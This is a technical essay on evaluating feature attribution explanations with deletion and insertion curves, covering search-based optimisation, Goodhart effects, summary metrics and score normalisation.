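An image divided into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, far too many to try. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, state that finding the best deletion order is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of famously difficult problems. Their proof starts from one of these, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They treat the features as cities and the model's output at each step as the distance to the next city.

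The proof has a gap, because the model's output depends only on which features are present, while the distance depends on which city the salesman visited last. But finding the best deletion order is still NP-hard. Another NP-hard problem is to arrange the points of a network in a row so that the links between them have the smallest total length. Suppose each point is a feature, and the model's output is the number of links between the features still present and those already removed. A link between the points in positions 3 and 7 counts at four steps of the deletion test, which is its length, so the sum of the outputs equals the total length of the links. Finding the best deletion order for this model would therefore solve the network problem.

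NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for real models. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, got good results on text with a simple method called beam search. It tries each word as the most important one and keeps the 100 best candidates. It then extends each candidate with every possible next word, again keeping the 100 best, until all the words are ranked. The search aimed to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every cut-off, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. For a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews, 19 words long on average, the search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings. Keeping only one candidate at each step still gave 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, against 4.75 seconds for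 LIME. The search also had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency separately, so the two tests conflicted little for this model.

Beam search builds the order one step at a time and can discard a word that would have improved the score later. Wang and Wang therefore optimise the whole order at once using simulated annealing, in a method called TRACE. It swaps two patches in the order and runs the removal test again. It keeps a swap that improves the score, and early in the search it sometimes keeps one that worsens it, which helps it escape orders that no single swap can improve. The search runs for 5,000 iterations.

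To check how close this gets to the optimum, they divided images into only 16 patches. For each k, they tried removing every set of k patches and recorded the lowest output. No order can go below this value at any step, so the resulting curve is a lower limit on the true optimum. They computed the matching upper limit for least-relevant-first removal. The curves that TRACE found lie so close to both limits that the gaps are almost invisible in the plots, which is strong evidence that the search works. An order can reach the limit at every step only if the best sets are nested. The small gaps therefore suggest, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion, that a single ranking comes close to the best output at every cut-off for this network and these large patches. An exhaustive check is infeasible for 49 patches, let alone for individual pixels, where the nesting condition may fail more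 badly.

Wang and Wang compared TRACE with eight existing attribution methods on 200 photographs, each divided into 49 patches. They set removed patches to zero and scored each method by its least-relevant-first area minus its most-relevant-first area. Each area is a sum over the steps, so the highest conceivable score is 48.

| Network | TRACE | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.69 | 16.24 (Grad-CAM) |
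| VGG-16 | 31.25 | 18.77 (IBA) |
| AlexNet | 21.83 | 8.13 (IBA) |
| GoogLeNet | 28.13 | 14.31 (Grad-CAM) |
| MobileNetV3 | 33.86 | 16.78 (Grad-CAM) |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.25 | 19.82 (Grad-CAM) |

Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the activity in a late layer of the network, and IBA adds noise to the network's internal signals to find which of them the prediction depends on. As expected, TRACE scores better than both, because it runs the removal test thousands of times on each image and they don't run it at all. The leading methods reach only 37 to 60% of the score that an ordering of patches can achieve. Part of the difference comes from patches that count against the predicted class. When TRACE removes these first, the model's confidence rises well above its starting point.

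The best order also depends on which output the evaluator records. When Wang and Wang optimised the order for the logit and then tested it on the probability, the ResNet-18 score fell from 31.69 to 24.98. This is still far above Grad-CAM's score, but the drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the other methods when two of them are excluded. The result for logistic regression doesn't apply here, because the probability of one class among a thousand also depends on the logits of all the others.

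### Faster ways to a high score

Running thousands of tests for each explanation takes a lot of computation, and two papers from 2026 try to reduce it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies greedy search. Greedy search divides an image into regions, tries each one, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats this with the rest, so the number of trials grows with the square of the number of regions. PhaseWin tries all the remaining regions only at the start of each phase. It then accepts the best one, drops those that contributed very little, sets the middling ones aside for later, and closely compares only the most promising ones.

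The test used CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with text, and 5,000 photographs that the model classified correctly. Each photograph had 50 regions.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Runs of the model per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| Novello and colleagues' method | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |

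PhaseWin scores slightly worse than the other search but uses half the computation, and both score much better than the methods that don't search for an order.

Gu and colleagues also correct a common justification for greedy search. A theorem guarantees that a greedy choice of k items achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, provided that adding an item never lowers the value and adds less the more items are already there. The usual greedy methods for images score a set of regions by the output when only those regions are visible, plus the drop in output when only those regions are hidden. The score of a set and the score of all the other regions therefore always add up to the same total. If the score had diminishing returns, this symmetry would give it increasing returns as well, which is possible only if the effects of the regions add up. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when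 regions interact, which is when a guarantee would be useful. Gu and colleagues offer other guarantees, but these assume that the image contains a limited number of blocks of evidence and that the first region from each block brings most of the gain. Greedy search can still find the best order without a guarantee, as it does for the bicycle. The saddle would come first if each part were scored only by the output when it alone is visible. But hiding one wheel lowers the output by 0.6 and hiding the saddle lowers it by only 0.1, so a wheel scores 0.6 in total and the saddle 0.5. The search therefore starts with one wheel, adds the other, and ends up with the best insertion order.

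Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, trains a second network to predict a good heatmap from the classifier's internal signals in a single pass, so it needs no search at the time of explanation. Computing the whole insertion curve for every training image would take too long, so the method divides the range from one pixel to all 50,176 into six equal parts and samples one cut-off from each. For each cut-off k, it keeps the top k pixels of the current heatmap, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the predicted class. On average, this raises the area under the whole curve. A hard choice of the top k pixels gives the training algorithm no gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores before sorting them and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off when it computes the adjustments.

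After training on 10,000 photographs, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averages 0.494 over four classifiers and 1,000 new photographs, compared with 0.422 for RISE. The results vary widely between classifiers.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 |
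| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 |

On VGG16, Ra-NEM comes fifth out of nine methods, although it is the only one trained on the score itself. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because it predicts a heatmap without refining it for the particular image, so the heatmap sometimes highlights the wrong area. On ResNet50, increasing the number of sampled cut-offs per image from one to eight raised Ra-NEM's score from 0.520, which is below RISE's, to 0.617. Ra-NEM's scores are therefore well below the highest possible, and its average lead over RISE is due in large part to RISE's poor results on ConvNeXt and ViT.

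Zhou and Shah's beam search, TRACE and the greedy searches on which PhaseWin builds all optimised these curves directly before Ra-NEM, although the Ra-NEM paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier method had done so. Ra-NEM adds a way to learn the optimisation once and reuse it for new images.

### Definition or proxy

These methods make it possible to ask whether the ranking with the best area is also the best explanation. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers who measure an explanation's quality by a score would use anything other than a search that maximises that score. Anyone who defines faithfulness by the area, as Yuan and colleagues in effect do, has no good reply. LIME and SHAP would then be indirect ways of approximating a ranking that a search can find directly, and the only remaining arguments would be about how much computation each method needs.

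Wang and Wang defend something close to this view. They call TRACE the principled explanation for the deletion test and point out that its heatmaps have a clear meaning, unlike those of many other methods. They say that if TRACE highlights part of a medical image, covering that part will change the prediction and keeping it will preserve the prediction. This is useful for debugging a model, and it is true regardless of one's view of faithfulness in general.

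Defining faithfulness by the area is a problem because the area can be computed in many ways. Insertion and deletion can give the best score to different rankings even in a model with three features, and so can logits and probabilities. Changing the replacement value can put still other rankings first. A strict definition would have to be something like "the best order for setting 32-pixel patches to zero, judged by the class probability". That is a good question to ask about a model, but it's much narrower than what a clinician or a loan applicant wants to know.

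In TRACE, Wang and Wang optimised one set of orders for most-relevant-first removal, and these orders scored very poorly when tested least-relevant-first. The prediction also collapsed when the patches they ranked as unimportant were removed first. The orders optimised for least-relevant-first removal did reasonably well on both tests. Wang and Wang attribute this to out-of-distribution inputs: a search for the fastest drop will find patches whose removal confuses the model, whether or not they contain evidence for the class. They recommend the difference between the two areas as the best target, followed by least-relevant-first removal alone, with most-relevant-first removal well behind both. On the definitional view, the orders with the fastest drop would be the most faithful explanations by the deletion test, which is hard to accept.

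If the area is only a proxy for faithfulness, Goodhart's law is a concern, since a measure that people optimise tends to stop being a good measure. Zhou and Shah tested this in several ways, and their results are fairly reassuring. They first scored their search on removal metrics that it had not optimised. It changed the predicted class by removing 25.2% of the words, fewer than any other method needed. Removing only its top word changed the class in 25.0% of sentences, against 26.4% for the best method. They then added random noise to the rankings, which should have made the search's score collapse if it had exploited quirks of particular word combinations. Its score fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but stayed the highest, even when the noise moved words by several places.

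In their most informative test, they knew which words a faithful explanation should rank highest. They gave the training sentences random labels, added clues that indicated the labels, and retrained the model so that only the clues could help it. The clue was a single word, a whole sentence, or a systematic replacement of common words, such as using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. In some versions both labels had a clue, and in others only one did. The table gives the share of clue words that each method placed at the top of its ranking, with the original area scores in the first row for comparison.

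| | Search | LIME | SHAP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion area, original model | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.578 | 0.218 |
| Single word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Single word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
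| Replaced words, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that the search is comparable to the other methods or better, and they recommend using it. The table supports "comparable", since the search has a clear lead only when the clue is a sentence that appears with just one of the labels. As they explain, deleting that sentence produces the kind of text that has the other label, so the planted answer matches the way the score works. In the other cases, the search finds the planted clues little or no better than other methods, despite its large advantage in area. When both labels have a planted sentence, for example, the plain gradient finds these sentences about as well as the search does, though it is last by a wide margin on area.

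Results for image models are similar. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, a metric that hides random sets of regions and checks whether the drop in output correlates with the total importance the explanation gave them. On CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin scores 0.172, greedy search 0.174 and the plain gradient 0.188. Yet the gradient's insertion area is only 0.440, about half that of greedy search. The comparison is a little unfair, because a search produces an order and its importance values are partly arbitrary. Even so, the searches' large lead in insertion area disappears on μ-fidelity, which is also meant to measure faithfulness. Ra-NEM does better on other tests. Its heatmaps change less than any other method's when noise is added to the image, and they change almost completely when the classifier's weights are randomised, as they should. These checks are useful, but a heatmap can pass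 both and still be wrong about what the model relies on.

Changing the model can raise the score much further. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognise whether a text was intact, had lost its top-ranked words or consisted only of those words. They wrapped it around an ordinary classifier, which still handled intact texts as usual, so its predictions and explanations for them stayed the same. When the detector classed a text as missing its top words, the wrapper set the confidence in the predicted class to zero. On film reviews, with the top 10% of words removed, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved on the unmodified classifier.

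This experiment uses a single cut-off instead of an area, and the trick can't be exploited when rankings are compared on one fixed model. The wrapped model responds to the gap in the text, and removing some other tenth of the words might well have the same effect. A defender of the definitional view could still call the scores correct, since the model does respond to the removal. But the score depends entirely on the model's behaviour on texts that would never occur in ordinary use, so two models that behave identically on every real text can get very different scores.

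Hsia and colleagues also manipulated EVAL-X, a metric designed to prevent this kind of problem by scoring the selected words with a separate model trained on many texts with missing words. They selected the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data, using nothing from the classifier except its prediction. The separate model recovered the correct label from these words in 83.7% of cases, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. Training the separate model on incomplete texts therefore does not stop an explanation from scoring well for the wrong reasons.

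Zhou and Shah attribute the weakness to a difference between testing predictions and testing explanations. Predictions are tested against labels withheld from the model, whereas a removal test needs only the model, the input and the ranking, all of which are available to the method that produces the ranking. The method can therefore run the test repeatedly before it outputs a ranking. A high area is better evidence for a method that doesn't use the test to build its explanations, such as integrated gradients, than for one that does, such as TRACE, where it mainly confirms that the search worked.

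They add that any attribution method could be made to win in the same way, by scoring explanations on how closely they resemble that method's own. Nobody would accept such a score without an independent argument for the method, and they see no difference in principle between such a score and the area under the degradation curve. They would rather judge explanations by whether these help people do something measurably better, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. Hsia and colleagues judge benchmarks by a similar standard. They argue that optimising a benchmark is legitimate, and that optimising a good one produces real progress, as it did when researchers competed to reduce errors on ImageNet.

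## What the single number leaves out

Even if the area is a fair proxy for faithfulness, it leaves out information that matters to someone using the explanation. It ignores the sizes of the attributions, and averaging hides the shape of the curve, the point at which the prediction changes and the differences between inputs. Researchers have proposed several ways to restore some of this information, but all of them have drawbacks.

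### The sizes of the attributions

A removal test uses only the order of the features. In the fragment "a terrible piece of film", the invented attribution gave "terrible" a score of 0.70 and no other word more than 0.12. Scores of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 in the same order would produce the same curve and area. Yet the first attribution implies that one word decided the prediction, while the second implies that all five mattered about equally.

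Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, show the same thing with a photograph of a bird. They rescaled one heatmap's scores to make the highlighted area more or less concentrated, without changing the ranking of the pixels. The four maps they print look very different but have the same deletion area and the same insertion area.

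Walker, Simon and colleagues prove in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024) that adding a constant to every pixel's score never changes the area, since the pixels stay in the same order. They consider this a flaw because the added constant makes irrelevant pixels look important. They also compare two nearly identical heatmaps of a warplane, one of which has visible noise across the background. The noisy map has the better insertion area, 0.992 against 0.975. This second example is less convincing because the gap is small and a clean map is not necessarily more faithful, although people may find it easier to believe.

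The area depends on how an explanation ranks the input features, not on the sizes of the scores it gives them. This matters in practice because the colours of a heatmap show those sizes. A paper that prints heatmaps next to a table of areas has therefore tested only part of what its readers see.

### The shape of the curve

Suppose a model has four features, a, b, c and d, each present (1) or absent (0), and its output is min(1, 0.9a + 0.3d). The model ignores b and c. With all four features present, the output is 1. The table shows the output after each removal under three rankings, and the mean of the four outputs, which serves as the deletion area.

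| Order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |
| d, a, b, c | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| a, d, b, c | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |

The first two rankings have equal areas but make different mistakes. The ranking a, b, c, d correctly puts the strongest feature first, but puts the other relevant feature last, behind two that do nothing. The ranking d, a, b, c puts both relevant features at the top, but in the wrong order. Someone who wants to know the single most important feature should prefer the first, and someone who wants a complete list of the relevant features should prefer the second. For comparison, random orders have an average area of 0.417.

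The third ranking is the best possible. Its curve is at or below the other two at every step, so it scores at least as well as they do under any weighting of the steps. When two curves cross, as the first two do, the weighting can change which ranking scores better.

Curves also cross in real evaluations. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained an image classifier together with a second network that produces a mask for each image. The mask marks which regions to keep, and noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the image replaces the rest. They compared the masks with occlusion to check whether the masks also explain the classifier's predictions on whole images. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the output falls at each position. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, divided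 the pixels of each into 50 equal groups by importance, and ran deletion and insertion with the same kind of noise.

| | Insertion area (high is good) | Deletion area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 57.20% | 18.66% |
| Learned masks | 57.46% | 16.01% |

The masks score better on both areas, and Formby and colleagues conclude that they are more faithful. But occlusion is steeper at first in both tests, and the masks only overtake it after about 20% of the pixels. In the insertion test, occlusion moves ahead again after roughly 60%. So occlusion is better for finding the few most decisive pixels, and the masks' tiny advantage in insertion area is their lead in the middle of the curve minus their deficits at both ends.

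One likely reason for the masks' slow start is that training pushes their pixel values towards 0 or 1. This separates the pixels worth keeping from the rest, but does little to rank the pixels within either group. In the plot, the insertion curve for the masks levels off after about half of the pixels, which matches the masks' average value. A reader couldn't tell this from the area alone.

### The flip point and rises in the output

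Hama and colleagues read the albatross's deletion area of 0.27 as the share of pixels that must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognising the bird. This reading is exact only if the curve drops in a single step, because the area is an average over every output threshold between 0 and 1. Each threshold, such as 0.5, contributes the share of the test during which the output is above it. Averaging these shares gives the area under the curve because it measures the same region in horizontal slices instead of vertical ones.

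"Completely stops recognising" corresponds to a threshold just above 0, which has the largest share of all. An average can equal its largest member only if all the members are equal. The output must therefore stay at 1 for the first 27% of the test and then be 0. With any other curve of the same area, the classifier completely forgets the bird later than the area suggests. All of the following curves have an area of 0.27:

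| Curve | Output falls below 0.5 | Output reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1, then drops to 0 | after 27% | after 27% |
| Falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 | after 27% | after 54% |
| Starts at 0.6 and stays there, then drops to 0 | after 45% | after 45% |
| Drops to 0.27 at once and stays there until the end | immediately | after 100% |

With two classes, the prediction changes when the output falls below 0.5, which happens anywhere from the start of the test to nearly halfway through.

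The area also doesn't show whether the output rises before it falls. Suppose a model's output starts at 0.6 and becomes 0.8, 0.4 and 0 as the evaluator removes three features, most relevant first. A second ranking gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The areas are equal, but removing the first ranking's top feature raised the output, so that feature was evidence against the class, while removing the second ranking's top feature had no effect. A developer would want to know about the rise because it could come from a sign error in the attribution method. Hama and colleagues note that curves for models that predict quantities go up and down much more than curves for image classifiers, so this omission matters more for those models.

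When the evaluator removes the least relevant features first, a rise in the curve can be a good sign. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) added images with masked pixels to the training data of image classifiers, then removed pixels from the bottom of each ranking, starting with those that had large negative scores. The logit for the class first rose and then fell, as it should when counter-evidence is removed before supporting evidence. Random rankings did not produce the rise. Without the masked training images, the logit fell immediately even for real attributions, probably because the masking itself disturbed the model. A low area in this test could therefore come from a poor ranking or a disturbed model, while an early rise suggests that the ranking has identified real counter-evidence.

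Formby and colleagues noticed a different rise, in the last 20% of the insertion curve for their masks. They checked individual images and found the rise mostly where the classifier's prediction was wrong. The last pixels inserted often traced the outlines of the main objects, so they suspect that completing these outlines causes the rise. They have not tested this explanation, but they could only arrive at it by looking at the curves.

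### Differences between inputs

Averaging over inputs loses information in a similar way. Here are invented deletion areas for three methods on four images:

| | Bird 1 | Bird 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Method B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Method C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Using A for birds and B for cars would reduce the average area to 0.05, so the choice of method matters even though the mean doesn't show it. Reporting the standard deviation would distinguish C from A and B, but it is the same for A and B, so it wouldn't show that they fail on different images.

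Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, warn that a method can get a good average by working very well on only one class. They propose a measure of consistency for classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. It is the share of inputs where removing the most relevant features first does more damage than removing the least relevant first, minus the share where it does less. The measure ranges from 1, when removing the most relevant first does more damage on every input, to −1, when it always does less.

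*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) instead adjusts the average score to reward methods that perform evenly across classes. In the example, this would favour method C. The adjustment is sensible for someone who must pick one method for all images, but it still wouldn't reveal that A is the best choice for birds. A table of scores by class would show this, and its only drawback is that it takes up more space.

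### Reading more from the curve

The simplest remedy is to print the curves. This preserves their shape and shows whether they cross, but readers have to judge which crossing matters. A plot of average curves can also mislead. If the output drops from 1 to 0 after 10% of the pixels are degraded on one image and after 50% on another, the average curve has a long plateau at 0.5, which neither image's curve has. Plotting some individual curves, or the range that contains most of them, avoids this problem.

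Other remedies replace the area with a different number. The next table applies three of them to the model min(1, 0.9a + 0.3d).

| Order of removal | Output after 1 removal | Output after 2 removals | Removals until output is below 0.5 | Early-weighted score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.59 |
| d, a, b, c | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.36 |
| a, d, b, c | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

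A score at a fixed budget is the output after the evaluator has removed a set number or share of features. A clinician can interpret it easily without knowing what a degradation curve is. *Signal or noise?*, a study of 12 attribution methods on 90 networks that classify electrocardiograms, reports the networks' AUROC after 30% of the input was altered. AUROC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, with the ranking from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, but only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM's ranking.

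The drawback is that someone has to choose the budget. In the example, the first ranking is better after one removal and the second after two. In the comparison between occlusion and the masks, an evaluator could make either method win the insertion test by choosing the budget. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for a good budget on four text datasets and found no clear answer. On long texts, larger budgets gave higher scores but made the scores worse at distinguishing real attributions from random ones. Reporting scores at several budgets alongside the areas is a reasonable compromise. For some of their tests, Gu and colleagues do this by giving how far the output has recovered once 30% or 50% of the image is visible.

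DFKI also lists a version that removes features until they account for a chosen share of the total attribution. This version takes into account the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. With a share of 70%, it would remove only "terrible" under the first attribution for the film fragment, but four of the five words under the flatter one.

The number of removals needed to flip the prediction has a natural unit, and users may want to know it. In the example, however, it can't distinguish a, b, c, d from the best ranking, since the two differ only after the flip. It also fails when the prediction never flips, as in the film fragment. DFKI's catalogue includes both removing features in the explanation's order and searching for the smallest set that changes the prediction. Only the first method tests the ranking, because the search produces a new explanation.

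The area already depends heavily on the top of the ranking. Novello and colleagues point out that most of the score comes from the first patches that the evaluator deletes or inserts. Šimić and colleagues go further and weight the early steps explicitly. Let Mᵢ be the i-th recorded output when the most relevant features go first, and Lᵢ the i-th output when the least relevant go first. The first of the n outputs is for the unaltered input. Their decaying degradation score is

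sum over i of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³,

divided by the highest value that this sum could take. The result is between −1 and 1. In a long test, the first quarter of the steps gets about 68% of the weight, and the first half gets about 94%. The score therefore mainly measures whether the very top and the very bottom of the ranking are right. In the example it breaks the tie in favour of a, b, c, d, because this ranking has the strongest feature at the top.

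Emphasising the early steps is useful when people will only look at the top few features, but the cube is an arbitrary choice. A square or a fourth power would also emphasise them, and could change which explanation scores best when the curves cross. The emphasis also makes the score more sensitive to anything unusual about the first few removals.

Šimić and colleagues then combine this score with their measure of consistency using the harmonic mean, so a method must do well on both. This brings back the original problem, because different results can give the same number. A score of 0.3 with a consistency of 0.6 gives 0.4, and so does a score of 0.6 with a consistency of 0.3. The combination also uses absolute values, so a method that always ranks features backwards can do as well as one that always ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues defend this by arguing that a user can reverse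 a ranking that is consistently backwards, but the user has to look at the separate scores to know that it is backwards.

### Scores that use the sizes

Gomez and colleagues keep the usual removal procedure but compute the correlation between each feature's attribution and the change in output when that feature is removed. They tested six heatmap methods on a ResNet50 that identifies bird species. In the deletion test, RISE had the best correlation, 0.57 against 0.31 to 0.36 for the others, but only the fourth-best area. The correlation therefore gives information about a method that the area doesn't. In the insertion test, all six correlations were slightly negative. Gomez and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the methods, because nobody had designed them to produce attributions that correlate with changes in output.

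#### Soft masking

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and Zhao and Aletras set a random part of that list to zero instead of deleting the word. The probability of keeping each number is the word's attribution in their sufficiency test, and one minus the attribution in their comprehensiveness test. A word with an attribution of 0.7 therefore keeps about 70% of its numbers in the first test and about 30% in the second. Both scores are normalised so that 1 is best. Because a single altered input uses the attributions of all the words, there is no cut-off to choose, and no word with a middling score is removed entirely.

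To evaluate this, they compared five attribution methods with random attributions on four datasets, and counted how often each score preferred the real attribution.

| | Whole words removed | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft masking is clearly better on average, although it did worse for comprehensiveness on one dataset and for sufficiency on another. However, choosing at random would score 0.5. The true chance level may be a little lower, because ties count as failures and the formulas produce some ties by treating any increase in the model's confidence as no change. Even so, a score that ranks the real attribution higher in 53% of cases is weak evidence about any one explanation.

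Soft masking can also give a perfect score to a useless attribution. If an attribution gives every word a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases it, so the attribution gets 1 on both. More generally, the formulas give high values to any attribution whose scores are all close to 1, whatever the model does. This may have happened with a news article that Zhao and Aletras discuss. An attribution with nearly equal scores for all words got 0.962 for soft sufficiency and 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 0.016 and 0.186 on the ordinary versions. They see this result as a strength of soft masking, since the model may really have weighed all the words equally. An evaluator could keep uniformly high scores from being rewarded by making the scores add up to a fixed total, but the result would then depend on the total.

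#### Magnitude-aligned scoring

Walker and colleagues penalize the usual insertion and deletion areas. At each step of an insertion test, they compare the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features inserted so far. The penalty is the average gap between the two. They subtract it from the insertion area and add it to the deletion area, which makes both scores worse.

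For example, in the additive model with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the output goes through 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 during insertion. If the attributions equal the effects, their cumulative share goes through the same values and the penalty is zero. Flatter attributions of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 give the same order, but their cumulative share goes through 0, 0.28, 0.54, 0.78 and 1. The gaps between these values and the output add up to 0.40, and dividing by the four features gives a penalty of 0.10. The flatter attributions therefore score 0.65 instead of 0.75, before a final rescaling. On the warplane, the penalty is 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the clean one, which reverses their order, with the noisy map scoring 0.809 and the clean one 0.908.

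Walker and colleagues tested the new score on a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, with ImageNet photographs and overhead images of landscapes. When they added a constant to every attribution, the existing scores didn't change, while the new score changed by 20 to 28%. They then measured how consistently each score ranked three attributions across 5,000 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the ResNet on ImageNet, magnitude alignment raised consistency from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. In all 24 comparisons, rankings with magnitude alignment also changed less when they used a different replacement value.

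These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The first result follows from the definition. For the others, Walker and colleagues deliberately chose attributions that look very different, for example in how noisy they are. Noise affects the penalty directly, whatever the image or the replacement value. A score that measured only heatmap noise, without running the model, could also rank these attributions consistently.

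A more basic difficulty is that the right sizes depend on the test when features interact. In the model min(1, 0.9a + 0.3d), inserting a and then d raises the output by 0.9 and then by 0.1. Deleting them in the same order lowers it by 0.7 and then by 0.3. Sizes of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore avoid the penalty only in the insertion test, and sizes of 0.7 and 0.3 avoid it only in the deletion test. The Shapley values, 0.8 and 0.2, are a reasonable way to divide the credit, but they incur a penalty in both tests.

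The method also discards some information that the ordinary area keeps. It adjusts the output curve so that the curve never changes direction, which removes any rise before a fall, and it adds up the sizes of the attributions without their signs.

### When the order is enough

Any summary discards something, but the area at least takes every step into account. *EvalAttAI* (2023), which uses deletion and insertion to compare attribution methods on three image classifiers, defends the area on these grounds. The defence is strongest when one curve is better than another at every step, because the curves' shapes then can't change which one scores better. Authors who report areas could say in one sentence whether this is the case.

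Ignoring the sizes of attributions can also be reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can read an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select the top few features. The notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants need only the last of these, because a lender doesn't have to say how much each reason contributed. For these notices, an error in the sizes matters only if it changes which reasons appear.

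One of their examples shows that a removal test can find such an error from the selected reasons alone. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default when both are present, and nothing when only one is. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Replacing these two factors with those of an approved applicant lowers the log-odds by 5.5, whereas replacing credit history and missed payments lowers it by 7. This comparison doesn't use the sizes of the attributions. Because it replaces exactly two factors, it suits a two-reason notice better than an area over the whole ranking.

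## Comparing scores across inputs and models

An AOPC of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model and the input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, measured these limits for several language models that classify short Yelp reviews. The highest score any ranking could get was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model, a closely related type, trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

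### Attainable limits in four small models

Edin and colleagues use four small models to show where the limits come from. Each model has four features and outputs 1.0 when all of them are present and 0 when none are. The score is the plain mean of the four drops.

| Model | Output | Drops in the best order | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0.1d | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
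| Concentrated | 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 0d | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| OR | 0.7 (a or b) + 0.3 (c or d) | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| AND | 0.7 (a and b) + 0.3 (c and d) | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The spread model is the four-feature example from earlier sections, which scored 0.75. The concentrated model's drops add up to 3.6, so its score is 3.6 / 4 = 0.90. Both models are linear, so each feature's effect on this input is its weight, and a perfect attribution is available for both. The scores still differ by 0.15 because the concentrated model loses most of its output at the first removal, while the spread model loses it gradually.

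Sufficiency has the same problem. Edin and colleagues compute it by removing the lowest-ranked features first, so lower scores are better. The perfect ranking gets (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.50 on the spread model and (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.35 on the concentrated one. These are also the lowest possible comprehensiveness scores, because the best removal order for sufficiency is the worst for comprehensiveness.

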